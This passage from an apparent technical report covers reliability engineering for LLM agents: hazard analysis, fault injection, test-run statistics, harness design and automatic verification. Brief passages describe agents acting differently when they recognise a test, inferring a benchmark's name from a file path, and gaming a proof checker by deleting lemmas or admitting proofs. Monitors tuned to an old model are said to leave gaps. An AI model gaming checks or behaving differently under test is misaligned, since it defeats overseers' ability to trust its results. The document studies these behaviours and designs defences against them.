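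*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts and can list events, change them and send email. In its example, a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues about the change and reveals the medical appointment. The harm comes from combining a tool that reads private events with one that sends messages, even though there is no attacker and every tool works as designed.

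To find this hazard, the team first lists the people whom the agent affects, including colleagues who never use it. They ask what each person values and turn each value into a possible loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is the exposure of private information. The colleagues value prompt notice, so another is a late update. The team then looks for agent behaviour that could cause each loss and writes requirements to prevent it. Here, emails may contain only the essential details of an event, and the agent must notify all attendees whenever it changes an event.

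A language model might not follow such requirements, so the team translated them into rules that other software can enforce. Each email must exclude data that is private to the recipient, and every calendar change must lead directly to one email per attendee. The team checked these rules in Alloy, a tool that searches all possible sequences of actions up to a fixed length. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private data, but it found none once the rules were added, and ordinary rescheduling remained possible. The check used a simplified model of the system and depends on correct labels for which data is private. The team had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a running agent.

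Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, apply STPA to a coding agent used inside an AI company. They do not use FMEA because it catalogues the failures of individual components and is less suited to risks that come from interactions. An FMEA might list "stop command doesn't work" as a failure mode, whereas one of the unsafe actions they identify is a working stop command that arrives after the agent has already done harm. The oversight team may have recognised the danger but had to wait for approval, or the warning may have sat in a queue.

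They also use a related method, the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), to examine how ordinary variation could add up to an accident even when every control works as designed. In one pattern, a careful reviewer who reads a coding agent's explanation of its changes before reading the code may end up confirming what the agent meant to do instead of judging the code independently. Another pattern is gradual drift, in which a company adds exceptions to permissions, removes alerts that rarely fire and leaves reviewers with more work. Each decision may be reasonable, but together they weaken several safeguards at once.

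The evidence for these patterns is limited. Carlucci and colleagues modeled a generic company from public documents, and they haven't confirmed that any of the hazards occur in practice. They acknowledge that other analysts could draw different control structures and find different hazards. They chose not to rank their findings because they had no data on frequency or consequences.

The *STPA Primer* makes the stronger claim that STPA finds all the causes that other techniques find and more. That's hard to establish because STPA's results depend so much on the analyst. A good FMEA team might also have listed "email contains private details" as a failure mode, and Pan's version of FMEA already includes failures between agents and tools. The practical difference is that FMEA leads engineers through the parts, which helps them find timeouts and changed formats, while STPA leads them through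 commands and feedback, which helps them find delays and harmful combinations. The travel company could use both, but neither would estimate how often the agent will fail.

### Fault injection and accelerated testing

Once engineers have a list of possible faults, they can use fault injection, which means deliberately causing some of those faults to see what happens. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for. Chaos engineering applies the same idea to live services. According to *ReliabilityBench* (2026), it grew out of Netflix's Simian Army, a set of tools that deliberately caused failures in the company's production systems.

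The table lists four injected faults for the booking agent. The tester judges each run by the final state of the payment and booking databases, since the agent may report success when it has failed.

| Fault | What the tester does | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Lets the payment go through but withholds the confirmation | The agent checks the refund's status, and the customer receives one payment |
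| Malformed reply | Cuts off a booking record after the first of three passengers | The agent notices the gap and fetches the record again |
| Changed schema | Renames the field that holds the fare | The agent finds the right value or stops, and doesn't guess |
| Corrupted memory | Plants a false note that the customer accepted a voucher | The agent checks the note against the booking before refusing a refund |

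Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends running such experiments at least monthly. Its *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* also advises teams to write down in advance which fallback should start, how much degradation is acceptable and how quickly the system should recover. Otherwise a team may be tempted to accept whatever the agent did.

Gou Tan and colleagues (2026) ran the fault-injection experiments that Pan's group cites as evidence that reliability depends on the software around a model as well as the model. Their tool intercepts the replies that a model sends back over HTTP, the protocol that web services use, and changes them before they reach the agent system. Testers don't need to alter the agent's code. The project's page, AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, lists 65 fault configurations based on six types:

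- Crash faults are server errors and timeouts.
- Omission faults are empty replies and replies cut to 30% of their length.
- Value faults are garbled characters and replies in the wrong format.

Each of the six fault types can affect either the text of a reply or a tool call within it. The fault can occur once, on the first three calls, on a random 30% of calls, or on every call. That gives 6 × 2 × 4 = 48 configurations. Eight more combine faults, and another nine place a fault at a particular point in the run.

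The team tested five agent systems with four models. The table shows the average number of percentage points that four of the systems lost across fault configurations on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. MapCoder passes work from a planner to a coder to a debugger. In MAD, agents debate an answer. AutoGen alternates between writing code and running it, and EvoMAC has several agents revise their work repeatedly.

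| Model | MapCoder | MAD | AutoGen | EvoMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6 | 24.2 | 19.4 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.3 | 18.3 | 21.4 | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.5 | 17.7 | 15.4 | 19.9 |
| Seed-1.8 | 46.8 | 19.1 | 20.0 | 20.6 |

In these figures, the ranking of the systems depends on the model, although according to the project page it is identical for all four. MapCoder is always the most fragile, but the other three systems change places. EvoMAC is the most robust with Claude and the second most fragile with each of the other models. Switching from MapCoder to any other system reduced the loss by more than 20 points, while switching models changed it by at most 6.5 points for any one system. A pipeline that can't return to an earlier stage seems a poor design for a company that expects faults.

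The fifth system, a software-engineering agent called Mini-SE, lost only 0.87 points. Its result isn't comparable with the others because the team tested it on SWE-bench Pro, a different and harder benchmark, and an agent that starts with a low score has fewer points to lose.

Truncated replies caused the largest losses. Agent systems often notice a server error and try again, but a truncated reply can look complete and pass to the next stage. The automatic diagnosis methods tested identified truncation only 4.3% of the time. When faults hit every call, losses reached 62 points, and MapCoder lost as much as 86 points under combinations of faults. These extreme conditions show how a system breaks, but few companies would keep an agent running through them.

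Faults in tools show a similar pattern. *AgentCheck* (2026) places test software between an agent and its tools and alters what the tools return. It tested each of five agent configurations ten times on each of twelve kinds of fault. They passed about 92% of the tests with faults in running the tool, but only 48% of those with bad data. One configuration used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, so current agents may do better. Still, the results suggest that the travel company should test more with plausible but wrong booking records than with error messages.

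Fault injection is also less informative when the system has deeper problems. Boston and colleagues planted errors in documents for an auditing agent whose components they knew were badly connected. Over 220 runs, they couldn't distinguish the documents with planted errors from the clean ones because the integration defects hid the difference. A team with such defects has to fix them before it can learn much from planted errors.

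Pan and colleagues treat fault injection as one form of accelerated testing, which concentrates on conditions likely to cause failures. Testers can run more tasks, make the inputs harder, or make the environment worse. Pump makers similarly run pumps hot so that they wear out in weeks, and can often use a physical law to convert the result into an expected life at normal temperature. Engineers have no comparable law for agents, so the failure rate under stress doesn't by itself give the failure rate in ordinary use.

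### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose the booking agent fails with probability *p* on each run, independently of the others. The probability that *n* runs contain no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

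*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 clean runs, the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 1%. To lower that bound to 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 clean runs. At that rate, if it handles a thousand refunds a day, it would still make a bad refund every ten days on average.

Any failures during the test raise the requirement:

| Failures observed | 95% upper bound | Runs for a bound of 1 in 1,000 | Runs for a bound of 1 in 10,000 |
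|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 6,300 | 63,000 |

An agent that only just meets the target, with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, has only a 5% chance of passing a test that requires 30,000 runs without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 285,000. A company therefore needs either an agent much better than its target or a larger test that allows a few failures.

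Typical benchmarks are far too small to support such claims. The Princeton group ran 26 airline tasks five times each. Even if an agent had passed all 130 runs, and the runs had been independent, the upper bound on its failure rate would have been 2.3%. In FMEA, the lowest occurrence score on the radiotherapy scale corresponds to a frequency of 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. Supporting that score by testing alone would take about 30,000 clean runs.

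Safety engineers have already faced this problem with aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed that standard statistical methods require too much testing to be feasible for life-critical software. For the aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, the 3/*n* rule requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer.

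They also rejected two possible ways to avoid this much testing. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the rate at which engineers find and fix faults, still require excessive testing. Running several separately written programs and comparing their answers doesn't avoid it either, because the calculation assumes that the programs fail independently, and experiments can't establish this at such low failure rates. The same problem arises if the travel company adds a reviewing agent. If the booking agent errs once in a hundred refunds and the reviewer misses one error in a hundred, multiplying the two rates gives an overall error rate of 1 in 10,000, but confirming that figure directly would again take 30,000 clean runs.

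*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes, in discussing ultra-high dependability, that Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993. Past success is weaker evidence than it seems. If engineers start by treating every failure rate as equally likely, then after *n* clean runs the probability that the next *m* are also clean is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 30,000 clean runs, the chance that the next 30,000 are all clean is only about one half. Stronger prior evidence would improve those odds, but engineers would have to justify it.

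Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study. The death rate on American roads was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

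Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that engineers can scientifically justify claims of reliability, but only at relatively modest levels. Butler argues on a NASA page that engineers who need more must turn to formal methods, which use mathematical proof instead of sampling. Nobody can yet prove that a language model will choose the right refund, but engineers can sometimes prove things about the simpler software around it, as Doshi and colleagues did in their model of the calendar agent's rules. If a payment service rejects every refund above $500 and its code is correct, engineers don't need 30,000 clean runs to show that the agent can't pay $5,000.

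Fault injection can also reduce the number of runs needed when engineers know how often a fault occurs. Suppose the payment service times out once in every thousand refunds. If the agent passes all 300 tests with an injected timeout, its failure rate after a timeout is probably below 1%. Timeouts would then cause at most about one failure in 100,000 refunds. Ordinary testing would need 300,000 runs without a failure to establish the same bound. This method works only for faults that engineers have thought of and whose frequency they know. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) addresses frequency by matching its injected faults to incidents observed with public tools. The 3/*n* rule still applies to faults that nobody has listed.

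### Why the calculation is harder for agents

For a booking agent, 30,000 simulated runs may be affordable. At ten cents a run, they would cost $3,000, far less than driving 275 million miles. But the 3/*n* rule depends on assumptions that agent tests rarely satisfy.

The 3/*n* limit assumes that somebody can recognise every failure. People can't carefully read 30,000 records, so the company would probably use software or another model to grade them, and that grader is most likely to miss silent failures. If it detects only a share *s* of failures, a clean result over *n* runs limits the detected failure rate to 3/*n* and the true failure rate to 3/(*sn*). A grader that misses half of all failures therefore doubles the number of runs needed to establish the same limit on the true rate.

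The test tasks also need to resemble the real ones. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a trial in which an agent screened new customers at a Vietnamese bank. The agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a rule for converting Vietnamese names dropped their accents. A test set of English names, however large, would not have revealed this error.

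Tuan and Sanyal try to reduce such gaps by generating tests from a formal description of an industry's rules. Their scenarios covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements they checked, compared with 33.1% for scenarios based on imagined types of user. The improvement over simply asking a model for test cases wasn't statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Pan and colleagues warn that most recent agent studies use simulated tasks or faults that the researchers constructed, and that field data must confirm the results before anyone uses them to estimate failure rates.

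Runs of an agent are often correlated as well. Suppose the company reaches 30,000 runs by repeating 300 test bookings a hundred times each. If every booking either always passes or always fails, the repeats add nothing, and the company effectively has 300 observations and a bound of 1%. In the more likely case of partial correlation, survey statisticians estimate the effective sample size as

*n*_eff = *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

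where *m* is the number of repeats per task and ρ is the correlation between them. With *m* = 100 and ρ = 0.2, the 30,000 runs are worth about 1,440, and the bound is roughly 1 in 480. Using this figure in the 3/*n* rule is an approximation, but it shows why new tasks are worth more than repeats. Correlation can also come from a shared tool or model service, since one bad update can cause many failures on the same day.

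A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Test bookings can have telltale signs, such as customers named Jane Test, fares in round numbers and a payment service that always replies instantly. Agents in an early version of the Princeton tests inferred the benchmark's name from a file path. If the booking agent follows the rules more carefully when it notices such signs, the test measures only that careful behaviour. The agent could also take more risks because it concludes that no real money is involved. Running more tests of the same kind reduces random error but not this bias. Testers can remove the signs, replay real requests with recorded tool replies, and compare the agent's behaviour with and without the signs, but they can't be sure they have found them all.

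Finally, changing the system makes earlier test results out of date, because runs count towards one total only if they all come from the same system. Suppose the company audits a thousand real refunds a day and changes the agent's prompt every week. It never has more than 7,000 results for one version, so its best possible bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 2,300. Retesting only the affected parts works well for conventional software with clear boundaries between modules, but it's much harder to tell which parts of an agent are unaffected, because a new sentence in a prompt can alter any decision the model makes.

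Tuan and Sanyal propose a certificate that covers only one version of an agent, so that nobody can apply an old approval to a new version. Replacing the model may also invalidate the evidence for the checks around it. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a company may have tuned its monitors to the old model's behavior, and that a new model can suddenly create a gap in monitoring. If the travel company had measured a catch rate of 90% on the old agent's errors, it would also have to measure that rate again on the new agent's.

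## The harness: the software that turns a model into an agent

The travel company rents its model from a vendor and can't change the model's inner workings. Its engineers can change the prompt, the tools, the rules for retrying and the limits on what a run may cost. These are all parts of the harness, so most of the engineers' work on the booking agent's reliability is on the harness.

Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, a study of the source code of eleven coding harnesses, define the harness as everything in an agent except the model. de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, sets four conditions that a system must meet while a task is running:

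- It runs a loop in which the model acts and sees the results.
- It gives the model tools to read and change something outside itself.
- It manages the context, which is the text the model receives on each call.
- It has at least one control that works even if the model disobeys.

A payment tool that rejects refunds over $500 meets the last condition, but a prompt telling the booking agent never to exceed that amount doesn't. The two are easy to confuse. Barbaste and colleagues found that in OpenCode, an open-source harness, the editing tool's description says an edit will fail unless the model has read the file first, but the code doesn't check whether it has.

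"Harness" has older meanings in software. A test harness is a set of scripts and stand-in components that runs a piece of code under controlled conditions. An evaluation harness runs an AI system through benchmark tasks and scores the results. An agent harness runs while the agent does real work. It also differs from a framework such as LangChain or AutoGen, which is a library for building agents. None of the eleven harnesses imports a general-purpose agent framework.

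The two definitions differ on very simple programs. One of the eleven, mini-SWE-agent, is a research harness with a core of about 100 lines. It adds every message to a list and never trims it, so it seems to fail de Macedo's third condition, but Barbaste and colleagues still count it as a harness. Their broader definition is more practical because engineers can record missing context management as a gap in the harness.

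### Where the term came from

The software developer Mitchell Hashimoto used the term "harness engineering" in *My AI Adoption Journey*, a blog post published on 5 February 2026. He uses it to mean that whenever an agent makes a mistake, the developer engineers a solution so that the agent never makes it again. For his terminal program, Ghostty, he keeps a file of instructions in which each line is based on a past misbehaviour. He also writes small tools that let agents check their own work, for example by taking screenshots.

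Six days later, OpenAI published *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), in which one of its engineers describes a product that his team built in five months without writing any code by hand. The company's coding agent, Codex, produced about a million lines, and the team, which grew from three engineers to seven, merged some 1,500 sets of changes. A commentary on Martin Fowler's website, also titled *Harness Engineering*, notes that "harness" appears only once in the text of OpenAI's article and suggests that Hashimoto's post may have inspired the title. That one use, in "evaluation harnesses", has the older sense of the word. According to Barbaste and colleagues, Trivedy of LangChain then defined the term more fully and popularised the formula "agent = model + harness".

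Lopopolo's team made slow progress at first because Codex lacked the tools and structure it needed. The engineers tried putting all their guidance in one large file, but it crowded out the task, went out of date and was hard to check automatically. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to other documents. They also turned many rules into linters, programs that check code automatically, and put instructions for fixing each problem in the error messages. Codex still copied poor patterns already in the code, and the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up until they gave that job to scheduled agents.

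Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand. But he reports no defect or incident rates, and OpenAI sells Codex, so his account is better evidence that the method can produce a working product than that the product is reliable. He also warns that the results depend on the structure of this particular codebase. The team let most changes through with few blocking checks because mistakes were easy to correct. The travel company couldn't do the same, since it may never recover a mistaken refund.

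### A refund's path through the loop

Suppose a customer asks for a $240 refund. The harness performs the same seven operations at each step of the task, and each operation can fail in its own way.

The harness begins by assembling the context from the refund policy, the tool descriptions, the conversation and the results of earlier steps. The main risk is leaving out something important. When a conversation grows too long, seven of the eleven harnesses have a model summarise the older part, a step engineers call compaction. A summary might omit that the customer has already accepted a voucher. In *Harness Engineering*, a talk on the same project, Lopopolo warns that compaction can also remove earlier instructions. Mistral's harness reduces this risk by putting the user's previous messages back alongside the summary.

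Next, the harness calls the model. The vendor's service may be overloaded, or the connection may drop halfway through a reply. The harness has to distinguish temporary faults from those that will recur. OpenCode retries after a temporary fault. If the context is too long, the same request would fail again, so OpenCode shortens the history before retrying.

The harness then parses the model's reply to find which tool to call and with what arguments. A reply can be malformed or cut off, and a cut-off reply is more dangerous because it may still look valid. If the text stops partway through the amount $240, a parser that repairs incomplete replies could read it as $24. Pi, another open-source harness, avoids this by not running any tool calls from a reply that reached the length limit.

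Before executing the call, the harness checks whether the agent has permission to make it. The check must cover the exact arguments the harness will use, since a rule based only on the word "refund" can't enforce a $500 limit.

During execution, the tool may return an error, hang, or do the work but lose the confirmation. Order matters too, because if the model asks for a cancellation and a refund at once, the refund could go out even though the cancellation failed. Anthropic's Claude Code runs tools in parallel only if their developers have marked them as safe to run that way.

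The harness then records the result in a log and adds it to the context for the next step. If the program crashes after paying the refund but before recording it, the agent will have no record of the payment when it restarts.

Finally, the harness decides whether to stop. It can stop too early, with the refund unpaid, or too late, with the agent repeating itself. Many harnesses stop when the model replies without requesting a tool, so an agent can end the run by saying it has finished, unless another check prevents it. To catch repetition, Google's Gemini CLI stops after five identical tool calls, while OpenCode asks the user after three. Claude Code, Codex and Pi did not detect repetition automatically in the versions that Barbaste and colleagues studied. A check for identical calls misses an agent that rewords its note on each attempt, so Gemini CLI also has a model look for loops once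 a run passes thirty turns.

### Seven subsystems

Barbaste and colleagues divide the harness into seven subsystems. The table gives the simplest and most elaborate form of each that they found.

| Subsystem | What it does | Simplest form | Most elaborate form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Alternates model calls with actions, and handles stopping and recovery | A plain loop (mini-SWE-agent) | A permanent log of events that can be replayed (OpenHands) |
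| Model integration | Builds the prompt and communicates with the model's provider | One template and one call (mini-SWE-agent) | Five ways of connecting and 29 provider profiles (Hermes) |
| Tools | Defines and carries out actions | One command-line tool (mini-SWE-agent) | 43 tools with declared rules for validation and permission (Claude Code) |
| Memory and context | Selects what the model sees and keeps information between sessions | An ever-growing list of messages (mini-SWE-agent) | Long-term memory that a separate agent maintains (Codex) |
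| Safety and permissions | Allows, blocks or isolates actions | Limits on steps and cost (mini-SWE-agent) | Fixed rules, a reviewing model and an operating-system sandbox (Codex) |
| Orchestration | Starts and coordinates other agents | None (Aider) | Agents that can start further agents (Claude Code) |
| Extensibility | Lets users add capabilities | Replaceable components (mini-SWE-agent) | A marketplace for plugins (Codex) |

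Codex has about 1.1 million lines of code, but size is a poor guide to reliability. Most of the extra code in production harnesses handles things like safety, the user interface and connections to other programs, rather than the task itself. About three fifths of OpenCode's code, for example, is in its apps and other client software.

Most of these harnesses were designed for programming, where version control can usually undo a bad edit. A booking agent needs the same seven subsystems, but with far more protection against repeating an action it can't undo.

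### Limits, retries and circuit breakers

Much of that protection comes from the field of distributed systems, in which programs on separate computers cooperate over a network that may lose or delay messages. Engineers there have long had to handle requests whose outcome the sender doesn't know.

The simplest way to stop a runaway agent is to limit its steps, cost or elapsed time. Costs can rise faster than the number of steps because the harness usually sends the whole history with every model call. If each step adds 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text), a ten-step run sends 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 55,000 tokens. A hundred-step run sends about 5 million, roughly 92 times as many. Providers often charge less for repeated text, but a runaway agent can still be expensive.

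A normal refund takes five or six steps, so the travel company might set the limit at 20. If the agent reaches the limit after cancelling the customer's seat but before paying the refund, she is left with neither a seat nor a refund. The harness should therefore pass the case to staff with a record of what the agent has done. Hermes, an open-source harness with a default limit of 90 steps, allows one final model call to summarise the work. Pi has no step or cost limit by design.

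Retries deal with temporary faults. A common rule is to wait one second before the second attempt, two before the third and four before the fourth, plus a small random delay so that many agents don't all retry together. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of failing, three attempts will all fail only once in a million calls. But during an outage failures aren't independent, and retries only add to the load.

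Retries can also multiply. Suppose the model calls the payment tool three times for the same refund after errors, the harness runs the tool up to three times per call, and the tool's network library makes up to three attempts per run. The payment service could receive 27 requests for one refund. Engineers therefore need one limit that covers all three layers.

A circuit breaker stops calls to a service that keeps failing. After five failures in a row, for example, the harness might block payment requests for a minute and then allow one through as a test. If that request succeeds, the harness lifts the block. Codex applies the same idea to the agent's behaviour, with a breaker that responds when its reviewing model repeatedly rejects the agent's actions within one turn.

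A breaker that counts only errors would miss mistaken refunds, because the payment service accepts them. The travel company could add a second breaker that counts refunds. If the agent normally pays 40 an hour, the harness could stop payments at 100 in an hour until someone investigates. Some harnesses keep the agent running by switching to a backup model when the main one is unavailable, but test results for the main model don't cover the backup, so the company would need to test both.

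### Paying a refund once

An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Looking up a booking is idempotent, but paying a refund is not. An idempotency key, a unique identifier that lets a payment service recognise a repeated request, makes the refund safe to retry.

The harness should create the key from the booking details and not from the model's wording, which may change between attempts. Here is how the $240 refund could survive a timeout:

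1. The model requests the refund. The harness checks permission, creates a key for this passenger's cancelled flight, and writes the request and the key to its log as "pending".
2. The harness sends the request. The payment service pays $240, but the confirmation gets lost.
3. After ten seconds, the harness stops waiting. It marks the outcome as "unknown", since it can't tell whether the service paid.
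4. The harness sends the request again with the same key. The service recognises the key and returns the original confirmation.
5. The harness marks the refund as "paid" and gives the confirmation to the model, which tells the customer.

Without the key, the fourth step would pay another $240. If the company handles a thousand refunds a day and loses one confirmation in a thousand, it would make about one duplicate payment a day.

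Marking the outcome as "unknown" also matters, because if the harness reported that the refund had failed, the model might apologise and issue a $240 voucher. The key wouldn't prevent this, because a voucher is a different action. The harness could prevent it by blocking any other compensation for the same flight until it has confirmed whether the refund went through.

The key should identify the individual refund. If it includes only the booking number, the service may treat a legitimate refund for a second passenger as a repeat. Services may delete old keys, so a harness that resumes a run days later should look up the refund's status before trying again. The key prevents duplicate refunds, but it doesn't stop the agent from refunding the wrong passenger.

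The harness can resume after a crash only if it has saved its state in a checkpoint. Suppose the program crashes just after the second step. On restart, the harness finds the pending request in its log and sends it again with the saved key. If it had kept the key only in memory, it would create a new one and pay twice. OpenHands writes every event to a permanent log. OpenCode does too, and keeps unfinished work in the same log so that it can continue after a restart.

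Going back to a checkpoint is different from resuming. Pi can return a conversation to an earlier point, but it leaves the files as they are. OpenCode restores both. Neither would reverse a refund, so the booking agent's log must keep a record of the payment even when the harness rewinds the conversation.

### How much the harness matters

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that automated the improvement of a coding harness while keeping the model fixed. The initial harness had only a command-line tool. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 attempted 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work, twice each. The same model then analysed the failures and edited the harness. For each edit, it had to predict which tasks the change would fix and which it might break, and the system reversed edits that didn't work. After ten rounds, the success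 rate had risen from 69.7% to 77.0%, compared with 71.9% for OpenAI's own Codex harness. Barbaste and colleagues mistakenly give 71.9% as the evolved harness's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues.

The gain is probably smaller than it looks. Lin and colleagues chose the best of ten versions using the same tasks on which they reported the result, which favours lucky versions. With 178 runs per version, the 7.3-point difference has a standard error of about 4.7 points if the runs are independent, although comparing versions on the same tasks reduces that somewhat. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the finished harness solved two more tasks than the starting version (75.6% against 75.2%) and used 12% fewer tokens.

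The harness also raised the Terminal-Bench scores of three models from other companies by 5.1 to 10.1 points. This suggests the improvements don't depend on one model, but the team had tuned the harness on those same tasks.

Lin and colleagues also added parts of the evolved harness to the original, one at a time. A memory of past lessons raised the score by 5.6 points, new tools by 3.3, and middleware (code that runs around each step) by 2.2. The new system prompt lowered it by 2.3. These results fit Lopopolo's preference for enforcing rules in software, but the two smallest differences each amount to only about four runs out of 178.

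The model predicted 51.4% of the tasks that its edits fixed but only 11.1% of those that they broke. Engineers who change a harness therefore need to rerun tests that seem unrelated to the change. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists improving a harness without breaking what already works as an open problem.

Simple harnesses score well on agent benchmarks, which is the main evidence that a capable model doesn't need a complex one for such tasks. Barbaste and colleagues collected developers' own SWE-bench Verified scores from spring 2026. Mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness, scored at least 74%, compared with 77.6% for OpenHands, 72.7% for Claude Code and 69.1% for Codex. The developers used different models and settings, so these scores can't be used to rank the harnesses. On Terminal-Bench 2, Lin's starting harness had only one tool and scored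 far above OpenCode's 47.2%.

SWE-bench Verified is also a weaker benchmark than it once seemed. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that models had seen some of its problems in training. It also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. A difference of a few points on it is weak evidence that one harness is better than another.

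Even a sound coding benchmark would leave out most of what the booking agent's harness is for. If a test scores only whether the agent solved the task, it doesn't measure whether the harness can resume after a crash or refuse a dangerous action. Gou Tan and colleagues came closer with fault-injection experiments, in which the choice of agent system mattered more than the choice of model, but they still scored agents on programming problems. The travel company could measure how much each refund mechanism helps by keeping the model fixed, removing the keys, checkpoints and breakers one at a time, and counting duplicate and unfinished refunds under the same injected faults.

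## Automatic verification of an agent's work

A harness can check an agent's claim that its work is finished by passing the work to a verifier, which compares it with some standard and accepts or rejects it. How reliable an acceptance is depends on the kind of verifier.

Suppose the travel company also uses a coding agent to write the function that calculates refunds. A customer who cancels should get the fare back minus a $30 fee, and a customer whose airline cancelled should get the full fare. The table lists the main kinds of verifier, from the strongest guarantee to the weakest.

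| Verifier | What acceptance shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The code has a stated property for every possible input | The property may not be what the company needs |
| Compiler or type checker | The code follows the language's rules and doesn't mix incompatible kinds of value | The amounts it calculates |
| Test suite | The code gives the expected results on the chosen cases | Every other case, and any expected result that is itself wrong |
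| Rule-based validator | This output breaks none of the listed rules | Anything the rules leave out |
| Second model as reviewer | Another model found no fault | Faults it overlooks, especially ones that mislead both models |
| Self-review | The agent found no fault on a second look | Any misunderstanding the agent still has |

A type checker can reject code that adds a date to a price. If the programmers define dollars and euros as separate types, it can also reject code that adds them without converting. It would accept a cancellation fee of $300 in place of $30, since both are in dollars. A test for one ordinary cancellation would catch that mistake, but it wouldn't reveal that subtracting the $30 fee from a $20 fare gives a negative refund. A validator that runs on every proposed refund could reject negative amounts and amounts above the original payment, but it would accept a refund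 that is $50 too low.

The order reflects how firm each guarantee is, not how much it covers. A reviewing model might detect that the airline changed its policy last week, which no compiler could. But compilers and fixed rules give the same verdict every time, while a reviewing model's verdict can vary, and a confident explanation from the agent may sway it.

### Proofs and specifications

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. In the proof assistant Coq, a small core called the kernel checks every step. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) describes Aria, a harness that uses the kernel to check whether a proof is correct. The researchers tested Aria on Iris, a Coq library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. They deleted the proofs of all 4,257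 lemmas (smaller theorems) in Iris's four core modules, kept the statements, and had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, write new proofs.

After each attempt, the harness runs the kernel on the edited file. If a step fails, the harness sends back the line number, Coq's error message and the statement still to be proved. The agent can retry up to 30 times. The harness also stops any step that runs for more than 300 seconds, because some proof commands search forever without returning an error. The agent proved every lemma, 79% of them on the first attempt, in about 380 hours of model time.

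The original proofs are public, so the model may have seen them in training. Kan and colleagues blocked access to the network and the version history, and they report that the new proofs differ from the originals except for trivial one-line cases. Aria also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had proved in Lean, another proof assistant, although Coq versions of that material existed. Memorisation would weaken the claim about the model's ability, but the proofs would still be valid.

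The kernel alone isn't enough, because an agent that can edit the file can pass its check without proving the target lemma. If the agent deletes a difficult lemma or replaces it with an easier one, the file still passes. Coq also lets users mark an unfinished proof as "admitted" or assume the desired conclusion as an axiom. Aria therefore blocks edits that introduce these shortcuts and checks after each turn that the target lemma is still there and unchanged.

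A correct proof can also establish the wrong thing. Suppose the travel company requires a proof that a refund never exceeds the fare. A function that always returns zero would satisfy this. The company could instead require that every refund equals the fare minus $30. That rules out the zero function, but the proved code would underpay every customer whose airline cancelled. The kernel checks the code only against the specification (the formal statement of what the code should do), not against what the company owes. For Iris, experts had already written the statements. Kan and colleagues leave writing specifications automatically to future work.

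*Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* (Shanmuganathan, Richter and Wehrheim, 2026) tests an agent that prepares code for formal verification. The agent builds a small artificial environment around one function so that a verification tool can analyse it without the rest of the project. The test used one bug from libuv, a widely used C library, and two from curl, a data-transfer program. The libuv bug was in an assertion, a condition that the programmer expects to hold whenever the program reaches that line. The assertion was off by one and rejected a valid Unicode character, so the developers corrected it. The tool found all three violations. On the corrected versions, it could establish safety only for libuv and returned "unknown" for both curl functions. A harness that uses such tools needs a rule for handling "unknown" results, and treating them as passes would give up most of the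 guarantee.

### Code that passes its tests and is wrong

Most companies rely on tests, which are much easier to write than formal specifications. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) measured how many errors a modest test suite misses. They had 69 combinations of harness, model and programming language write the same program, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Forty-eight of the programs passed all 200 acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, those 48 programs were wrong an average of 387 times each.

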